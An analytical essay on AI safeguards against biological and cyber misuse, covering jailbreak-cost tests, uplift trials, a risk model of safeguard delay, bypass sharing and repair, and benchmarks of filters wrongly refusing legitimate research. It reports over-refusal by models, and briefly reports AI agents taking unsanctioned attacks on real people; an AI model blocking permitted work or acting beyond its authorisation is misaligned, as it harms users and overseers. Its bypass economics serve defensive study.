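FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured the cost of a bypass in money instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its tests of four leading models, under identical conditions, for a reliable way to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no reliable bypass for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for less than $300, about 1% of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical novice attacker. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, which would be a first step towards something like the packaging rules.

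Other results from the same summer look worse for the strong models. The technology company Cisco tested major chatbots for biological weapons information and found none fully resistant, with success rates as high as 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). This does not necessarily contradict FAR.AI, because a model can let some answers through and still not provide reliable help. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reports that a security researcher got past Fable 5's filters in under two days, though the material concerned cyberattacks and chemical processes, not biology.

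These tests show only that the safeguards held against the effort the testers made, and the safeguards keep changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, days after FAR.AI published its results, Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false refusals, while still barring virology and toxicology. FAR.AI's July results may therefore not apply to the August version of the model.

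### What novices can do at a screen

The time needed to bypass a barrier measures its strength, but not what an untrained person could do after getting past it. Uplift studies try to measure that. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several AI models, while the others had only the internet.

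Ten participants, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, with or without AI. The eight sets of tasks included troubleshooting virology experiments on paper and controlling simulated laboratory equipment. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

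AI made the novices 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of odds, and the share of correct answers rose by less, from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, so finding information mattered less.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of these sets. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

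According to the researchers, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for good or harm. This figure comes from an AI analysis of participants' free-text notes and counts people who wrote nothing to indicate difficulty with safeguards, which is weaker evidence than reporting little difficulty. The suggested topics for the notes included getting stuck and unhelpful answers, but not refusals, so someone who hit a refusal and moved on might not have mentioned it. It is also unclear whom the percentages count, because a companion figure, the 83.1% who tried to check the AI's answers, can't be a simple share of 57 people or fewer.

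The models and how participants accessed them also matter. Participants used mid-2025 models through the study's own platform, where the filters may have differed from those in the companies' consumer apps. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with stricter safeguards, became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Some participants already had experience testing AI models or writing instructions for them. Many of the tasks were exam questions about laboratory methods, which a good filter should often allow.

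Zhang and colleagues found that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely hindered people answering test questions on that platform. This doesn't establish their broader conclusion that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. A year later, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. This suggests that newer safeguards intervene much more often, though not necessarily against the right people. It also makes the uplift study harder to repeat, since some of the answers would come from Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

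Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter people better than refusals. A determined user recognises a refusal and looks for another route, but may spend days following bad advice. That would be powerful friction, but terrible for a vaccine researcher whom the filter had misjudged. After a refusal, the researcher would at least know to look elsewhere.

### What novices can do in a laboratory

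Answering questions about an experiment is much easier than carrying one out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

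Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model of all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

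The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine work, but often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, evidently because watching someone handle a pipette teaches things that text does not.

This was by far the largest public trial of its kind, since earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had AI, and that those who used it more did better. But those who used AI more may also have been more persistent in the lab, and the institute gives no figures for a comparison group on these tasks. For written plans, it reports that the odds of producing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for novices using AI as for novices using the internet alone.

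The blog post *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes from the Zhang and Hong studies that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. That seems right for the models of mid-2025. The post also raises a case that neither study tested, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The need for physical skill would then offer much less protection.

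If the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help in the lab, their safeguards had little harm of that kind to prevent. Similarly, Oregon had few serious antifreeze poisonings among children before it required a bittering agent. Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5 suggests that it is no longer safe to assume models give novices so little help.

### What a delay is worth

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to turn the time lost to safeguards into an estimate of risk. They consider novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The risk in any given situation is

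R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, so multiplying it by a gives the expected number of successes.

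The success curve p(t) depends on the help available. There is one curve for a world without the AI model, another for the model without safeguards, and a third for the model with them. The uplift that matters is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without any model. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without a model uses the unprotected model's curve, which contradicts its own definitions and is presumably a slip.)

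Safeguards increase the time someone trying to misuse a model needs to reach a given chance of success. Suppose the person needs r answers from the model and can use Q answers a day. With an unprotected model, this takes r/Q days. Safeguards add a time E(r), which the developer estimates by paying testers to look for bypasses. The extra time prevents harm only if it makes someone give up.

A simplified, hypothetical example shows how much depends on that patience. Suppose the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution, in which many give up early and a few go on for a very long time. If the average is m hours, the share of attempts that continue despite an extra delay of d hours is e^(−d/m), regardless of how much other work the attempt requires.

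| Extra time lost to safeguards | Attempts left if people average 10 hours | Attempts left if people average 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 99.9% |
| 7 hours | 50% | 97% |
| 140 hours (7 hours, twenty times over) | almost none | 50% |

The forty-fold improvement in the institute's tests would therefore stop half of the impatient group but only about 3% of the patient one. The impatient group may also have posed little danger to begin with. If the harmful project takes 200 hours even with an unprotected model, almost nobody in that group would finish it, so halving their number would prevent almost no harm.

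For the patient group, suppose that 100 people start each year and that everyone who puts in the necessary time succeeds. Without AI, the project takes 600 hours and five people finish. An unprotected model cuts the time to 200 hours, and 37 finish. Adding a single seven-hour delay lowers that number to 36, and a 140-hour delay lowers it to 18. A 400-hour delay would cancel out all the time the model saved, leaving no uplift. A safeguard that can be beaten can therefore still work, but it has to use up a good part of the time that the AI saves.

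Seven hours could matter much more for a harm that takes an afternoon. Many of the paracetamol patients interviewed in Oxford had acted on impulse, whereas a project that takes weeks of laboratory work attracts different people. Yet Clymer and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to quick harms, because a few answers may be enough to cause one and the developer has no time to react.

They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Most of those inputs would come from expert judgement, because no survey can measure how long a representative sample of would-be bioterrorists would persist. The model also assumes that safeguards work only by causing delay, although the prospect of being reported to the police might deter someone who has months to spare. It is still useful because a developer who applies it to claim that seven hours is enough has to specify which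 attackers that would stop.

### When one person shares a bypass

A toddler who gets a cap off opens only one bottle, but someone who finds an AI bypass can post it online for every user of that model to copy. Seven hours of work shared among 1,000 people comes to about 25 seconds each. If finding and copying the bypass takes ten minutes, the share of the example's impatient group that remains rises from 50% back to 98%. The average user's skill then matters much less than the skill of the best person willing to share. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in bypasses, so sharing can also be private.

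Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind, in which a universal bypass appears after a hypothetical model has been in use for many months and the safeguards stop working completely. The risk rises gradually, because people still need time to do the rest of the work. In their example, it takes three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer who repairs the safeguards within a month, or restricts access to the model if it can't, stays below the limit. But the three months depend on the numbers they chose, and they assumed that the bypass would not prompt more people to try, although a widely publicised one well might.

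Repairing bypasses works because a long project needs help repeatedly. The hypothetical developer's experts judge that a novice could use no more than three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. A bypass that lasts 24 hours would then yield at most three usable answers before the user had to find another. This limit would not hold if people could usefully ask most of their questions in advance. It is more plausible for laboratory work, where the next question often depends on what has just gone wrong.

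Suppose someone in the patient group needs help on 20 separate days and the developer repairs every bypass overnight. A person working alone must search for seven hours each time, for the total of 140 hours shown in the table, and half of the attempts remain. If other people post a new bypass every day, copying 20 of them at ten minutes each takes just over three hours, and 98% of attempts remain.

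Bans help here because an account is harder to copy than a piece of text. If the user also loses an account on each of those 20 days, and getting a new one past the identity check takes ten hours, the total is about 203 hours and 36% of attempts remain. Repair and bans also reinforce each other, because once a filter recognises a published bypass, the developer can identify anyone who tries it. Paying for reports can also reduce the supply of bypasses, if it persuades people to sell them to the developer instead of posting them.

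Some evidence suggests that developers can repair specific bypasses. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) says its researchers found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including for biological risks, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to mitigate them. In the summer of 2026, a bypass of Fable 5 prompted US export controls. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had withdrawn the model and brought it back with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The bypass involved cybersecurity, not biology, and the figure doesn't cover techniques not yet reported.

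Developers can only fix the bypasses they know about, and AI Frontiers argues that researchers who discover one still lack a safe and reliable way to tell the company. Companies also need to warn each other, since a bypass for one model may work on another. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* says the forum has set up a system for sharing threat information among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the two models whose safeguards were bypassed for under $300 in FAR.AI's test, Gemini comes from a member and Grok does not, which suggests that sharing warnings is easier than getting every company to act on them.

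## Biology filters and the researchers they block

Blocking more requests can make a filter harder to get past, but many of the extra blocked requests will come from people doing legitimate work. For them, a false refusal is like a safety cap that someone with arthritis cannot open. In 2026 three teams measured how often AI systems refuse legitimate biology requests. The strictest systems refused many of them, and some filters seemed to respond more to how a request was worded than to what it would produce.

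### Routine research and concealed hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, models that can open files and run software, on 107 biology tasks. Experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. In one, the user asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might. The experts invented the other 46 tasks, which look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard that becomes clear only when the agent analyses the attached data.

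The researchers tested 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software it works in. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91).

A filter that reacts to wording would produce this pattern. The antivenom request contains the word "toxin", while a hazardous request may contain only milder technical phrases such as "protein expression". Making the filter react to those phrases too will catch more hazardous requests but block even more routine work.

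However, the experts wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine tasks were full of them, so a filter that checked only the request was bound to do badly. The results show that wording can cause these filters to make mistakes, but not that the filters block more honest users than dangerous ones in practice. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 16 configurations involved only ten models from four companies.

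Most refusals came from the filter, before the task reached the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable rather than carry it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. This small improvement is based on the few runs that got past the filters.

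Half of the 16 researchers, including the lead author, work at LatchBio or American Wetware, which have a commercial interest in AI tools for biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes one of them, Patrick Boyle, describing his daily experience with leading models as "one of frustration". The commercial interest and the frustration could have influenced which tasks the team considered routine, though neither is a reason to doubt the counts. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the tasks are routine because the team has published only two of the 107, for safety reasons.

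### Why a refusal rate can mislead

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set had similar wording but concerned different proteins: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a "dual-use" target, such as a toxin, that could be used for either medicine or a weapon. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

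Ranking models by this rate would put a model that refuses everything first. Weidener and colleagues prefer Youden's J, a standard measure for diagnostic tests:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones scores 1. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0.

| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
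|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Weidener and colleagues call the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 a regression because refusals of benign requests more than doubled while refusals of dual-use requests did not increase. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request in the test, so those refusals could not have increased. They also did not test whether Opus 4.7 is harder to bypass.

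J also depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. The dual-use requests had a plausible research purpose, so refusing them is not always right. Weidener and colleagues wrote another 15 requests with no such purpose, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused those 96% of the time. Calculating J with these requests instead of the dual-use ones moves Gemini from eighth place to second.

### Targeting refusals more narrowly

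In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried to define what a model should refuse. Their 542 prompts fall into three groups. The first covers a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to discuss with almost anyone. The second covers dual-use research, which they would open to verified scientists. The third covers ordinary biology, including basic questions about risky subjects, which a model should always answer.

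Most of the 52 models tested answered more than 98% of the ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of prompts in the first two groups (96.4%) but answered only 76.3% of the ordinary questions. Most of its false refusals were on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

These results look much better for researchers than the other two teams' results. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the benign requests in RefusalBench but about 2% or fewer of BioTIER's ordinary questions, probably because BioTIER's ordinary questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's requests are for professional design work. A filter that blocks a protein designer every day may rarely block a student. BioTIER also counts it as correct to refuse to help an unverified user with dual-use research, even if that user is a virologist doing their job.

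Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that better targeting is possible. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate in BioTIER's first two groups rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on ordinary questions changed by at most about two percentage points. Some of the new refusals may still have affected legitimate dual-use research, which the ordinary questions do not cover.

BioTIER also casts doubt on one of RefusalBench's results. Kimi K2.6, which refused almost everything in RefusalBench, refused fewer than 30% of the prompts in BioTIER's first two groups. The prompts differ, and the teams may also have accessed the model through services with different filters.

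### Sending biologists to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company wanted to release the model quickly and was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. Anthropic later explained that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. If a filter cannot distinguish the two, the surest way to catch disguised requests is to block nearly everything. Waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

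Anthropic said its safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but readers can infer little about biologists from that average. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, the filter could have rerouted all of their sessions while the total stayed below 5%.

In *Fable is not a useful model*, genomics software developer Rob Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite a widely used RNA analysis program in another programming language. The filter immediately flagged the request, and the system offered Opus 4.8 instead. Opus models had already helped Patro with similar rewrites, so the false refusal prevented Patro from using the best model but not from getting help.

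Rerouting can also be easy to miss. Anthropic says it informs users, but according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the company's programming tool recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer. A scientist running hundreds of automated analyses could get results from two different models without noticing.

Anthropic's August update, which cut biology rerouting by about 85%, mainly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. The company acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom, as an example of valuable dual-use work. A similar project today would probably trigger the filter, which still covers toxicology and molecular design.

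### Security defenders

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem, because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, a figure that includes answers too vague to use. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can exploit them.

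The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests contained those words, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals occurred without them. This weakens Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that such vocabulary drives refusals. In their other analysis, a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning predicted refusals well, while the warning words and claims of authorisation together predicted them little better than chance. The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to an attack, so removing a few words from a blocklist would not solve the problem.

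Students who said their work was authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who did not. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Anyone can type such a claim, and people trying to get around safeguards often do, which is some reason to distrust it. Checking a user's credentials before granting access would provide better evidence of authorisation.

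Filters on newer models make similar mistakes. The technology writer Mike Loukides used Claude to compile a daily digest of technology news until the cybersecurity filter on Sonnet 5 blocked it, apparently because a description of one website mentioned "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". After Loukides changed the description, the tool worked in a new conversation, but the original conversation stayed blocked.

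### When many false refusals might be worth it

Anthropic defends its broad filter by saying that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". That can be a good argument even if nearly everyone the filter blocks is innocent. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks a million requests a year, and each false refusal costs $100 in lost time and poorer work. The total is $100 million a year, so the filter breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points.

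These numbers are invented, and the same reasoning could justify almost any filter if the assumed catastrophe were large enough. To use this reasoning, a developer would first need evidence that the unprotected model gives attackers substantial help. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards, but this is the company's own assessment. The large public laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and tested novices.

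The developer would also need to show that the filter stops those attackers, and that a narrower one would not work nearly as well. Testers could run the same disguised hazardous requests through the June and August versions of Fable 5's filter. If the August version caught just as many, the June version's extra false refusals prevented little misuse. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no rates.

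Real cases would help too. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* may describe one, but the bioweapon purpose is only "possible". Unless someone outside the company can establish what the researchers intended, a prevented attack may look the same as a false refusal.

### Do blocked researchers go elsewhere?

A filter prevents less harm if the people it blocks can get the same help from another model. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts in BioTIER's first two groups. They did not grade the answers, so some may have been wrong or of little use, but anyone Claude refuses can easily find a model that will at least try to answer.

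The evidence that legitimate users switch models is anecdotal. Loukides ran the blocked news tool on another Claude model and a very similar tool on GPT-5.6. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a developer who grew so frustrated with Claude's help on machine-learning research that he built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when serving them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills in training.

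None of the three biology studies followed users after a refusal. Researchers could survey biologists about what they did next, much as Cicero and Ellis asked OxyContin users about the new tablet. Developers could also check whether biologists returned to Fable 5 after the August update and compare them with users in fields the update did not affect.

Without such data, a fall in false refusals is hard to interpret, because the filter may have improved or biologists may have stopped asking. A fall in poison centre calls is ambiguous in the same way, since there may be fewer poisonings or just fewer people calling.

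### What a two-sided pass mark would measure

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes parts of an AI equivalent of the two-panel packaging test. Developers would report how well their safeguards perform on shared tests, how easily people can bypass them, and how often they block benign requests.

A standard should set separate minimums for safety and usefulness instead of relying on a single score such as J. Refusing one percentage point more of dangerous requests raises J as much as reducing false refusals by one point, although the first may matter far more.

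Bottle caps must keep out 80% of children over the full test and let in 90% of adults. If we apply those figures to BioTIER, only Grok 4.20 seems to pass. It refused 80.2% of the prompts in the first two groups and answered more than 95% of ordinary questions. The strictest Claude models block enough but answer too few ordinary questions, and the other models block too little. By July, Grok's refusals had fallen to 68.0%, so it would have failed. An 80% mark is probably too low for catastrophic risks, but the example shows why a model would need retesting whenever its safeguards change.

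The usefulness test should also count finished projects, because a single refusal can stop an automated analysis. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of steps at random, only 36% of 20-step projects will finish without interruption. When the system reroutes a request to a weaker model, testers would need to measure how much worse that model's work is.

Finally, the standard would have to specify which users the test panel must include. The adult packaging panel leaves out people over 70. An AI panel of students and family doctors would leave out virologists, and might pass a filter that makes a model useless to them. GovAI recommends separate results for each version of a model that a developer offers. If virologists can get a less restricted version, testers should check how well it works for them and how often people who only claim to be virologists get access to it.

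## Access checks and the substitutes for a restricted AI model

A developer that wants to give virologists a less restricted model has to find out who is a virologist. Managed access can be as simple as an identity check. In a vetted-user programme, the developer also asks what people do and why they need the system. With tiered permissions, people get more freedom as they pass more checks. In the narrowest form, the developer gives access only to a few organisations it has picked. Any of these can keep a dangerous capability from people without approval, but only until they can get something similar elsewhere, which for hacking skills has recently taken months rather than years.

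### What the schemes ask of users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted to give the people who defend important software a head start.

About 50 organisations had access to the model at first. Anthropic added about 150 more in June, each of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

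Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can use with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's checks therefore now determine which safeguards users get rather than whether they can use the model.

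OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Everyone gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more capable.

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access levels with a request to demonstrate a publicly known software flaw. The default model declines and offers safer help. At the middle level, the model writes a demonstration for the user's own test system, and only at the top level will it try the demonstration on a live target. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security. This is sensible because anyone who steals a vetted account also gets its permissions.

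The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, has proposed a scheme for managing access to biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. The scheme, described in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), sorts the tools into four risk levels. The checks are lighter for someone who uses a tool on the developer's computers than for someone who downloads it.

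| Risk level of the tool | Checks before downloading it | Checks before using it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | None | None |
| 2 (low) | Email or phone number, and affiliation | None |
| 3 (medium) | Also identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason to use the tool | Email or phone number, and affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Also plans for a specific project, such as grant documents | Also identity, a link to the scientific community and a reason to use the tool |

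The lighter checks make sense for hosted tools because the developer can watch for unusual use and cut someone off, but can't take back a tool that someone has downloaded. Even the strictest level requires less than companies that make DNA often require of customers who order sequences resembling a pathogen's, partly because an AI tool supplies only information.

Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews and a workshop, not on trials of the checks, so nobody knows how many malicious applicants it would stop. Checking someone's employer can expose an impostor but reveals little about what a real employee intends. A Sri Lankan pesticide seller could see that a customer was drunk or upset, which an automated email check can't detect.

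Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while a legitimate user is running it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack.

### Who is left out

An independent researcher may have none of the credentials that an established professor can easily produce, such as a university email address, a list of publications and a grant. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against people at newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. Their framework therefore lets developers accept a reasonable explanation in place of some credentials, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person rather than a program to make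 the decision. But reviewing applications by hand takes staff time that many academic developers don't have, so shared platforms that handle the checks for many tools would help.

Hosted access can also help people in poorer countries. A free download is of little use to a laboratory without the hardware or expertise to run it. If the developer runs the tool and charges little or nothing, more scientists may be able to use it than if anyone could download it.

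Project Glasswing gave access to two hundred partners, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic said would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The partners were in a little over 15 countries, so most countries had none. A water company without access still benefits when a partner fixes software that the company uses, but it can't use the model to search its own systems.

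Access can also depend on government decisions. In June 2026 a US export control directive suspended all access to Mythos 5, and when Anthropic began restoring it, the notice covered only "a set of US organizations". A hospital abroad that relies on such a model could suddenly lose it without having done anything wrong.

To show how heavy these burdens are, developers would need to publish how many applicants they reject, which countries those applicants come from, and how long the others wait for access.

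### Switching to an open-weight model

For an honest user, a substitute can be cheap and good. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on the blog bede.im, describes putting one question to Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and four leading open-weight models. The question was about a method for removing human cells from patient samples so that laboratories can study the microbes in them. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and every other model answered. The colleague who wrote the question, an expert in the method, gave the best open-weight answers 85% and the Opus 5 answer 75%. One of the 85% answers cost five cents, about twice as much as the refusal. One question with one grader is weak evidence of which model is better in general, but a user refused by Opus 5.5 could clearly have got an answer from another model.

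A malicious user can also switch to another model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models. The researchers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. They also ran simulated attacks on company networks, including one with 32 steps that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

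GLM-5.2, the stronger open-weight model, came out in June. It matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and got about as far on the simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The other open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leading one. The estimate therefore applies to the best open-weight model rather than a typical one.

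The substitutes were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals hardly hindered the researchers.

Mythos Preview came out in April, so a lag of four to seven months would have produced an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against extrapolating this way, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump and the open-weight models AISI tested had only caught up with models from before it. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, still trailed the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The simulated networks also had no one trying to stop the attack, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-guarded company.

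Displacement works differently with AI models than it did with OxyContin, where some users moved to heroin and faced greater danger. Someone who moves to an open-weight model gets a weaker tool for a few months, which benefits everyone else, but no developer is monitoring their use any more.

A company can't use the number of accounts it bans to show that it has reduced harm. One person may have opened many of the accounts, and some of the owners will have been innocent. A rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. Banned users may also have continued the misuse with a downloaded model. To show that harm fell, the company would need evidence of what banned users did next, or of a drop in attacks that it could trace to the bans.

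### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Someone might rebuild a restricted biological tool from the paper that describes it, even if nobody offers an open-weight version. AISI warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that this could undermine safeguards on closed tools. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether four coding agents could rebuild three tools. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text. The agents made 72 attempts in total, three for each combination of agent, tool and text.

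| Tool | Average cost per attempt | Best result, as a share of the original's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed tool for designing molecules | $12.73 | 101.8% |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | $19.22 | 112.5% |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | $31.24 | 60.0% |

Each score measures only one function, which the agents could concentrate on, so an agent that scored above 100% did not necessarily build a better tool. The table leaves out six high scores on RFdiffusion3, from attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol returned known structures instead of designing new ones. The 60% attempt produced an unnaturally narrow range of structures, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't count any attempt as a clear success. Twelve hours may have been too short, since the original developers' training code scored zero in the same time.

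The result for the closed tool matters most for managed access, but it is weak evidence. That tool was the simplest of the three, and its score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful. Every attempt scored between 98% and 102%, so the test was probably too easy to distinguish a good copy from a poor one.

The other two tools were already public, and the agents may have remembered them from training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN. That might help explain why withholding the full paper and providing only the abstract lowered the agents' average on that tool only from 92.2% to 84.5%.

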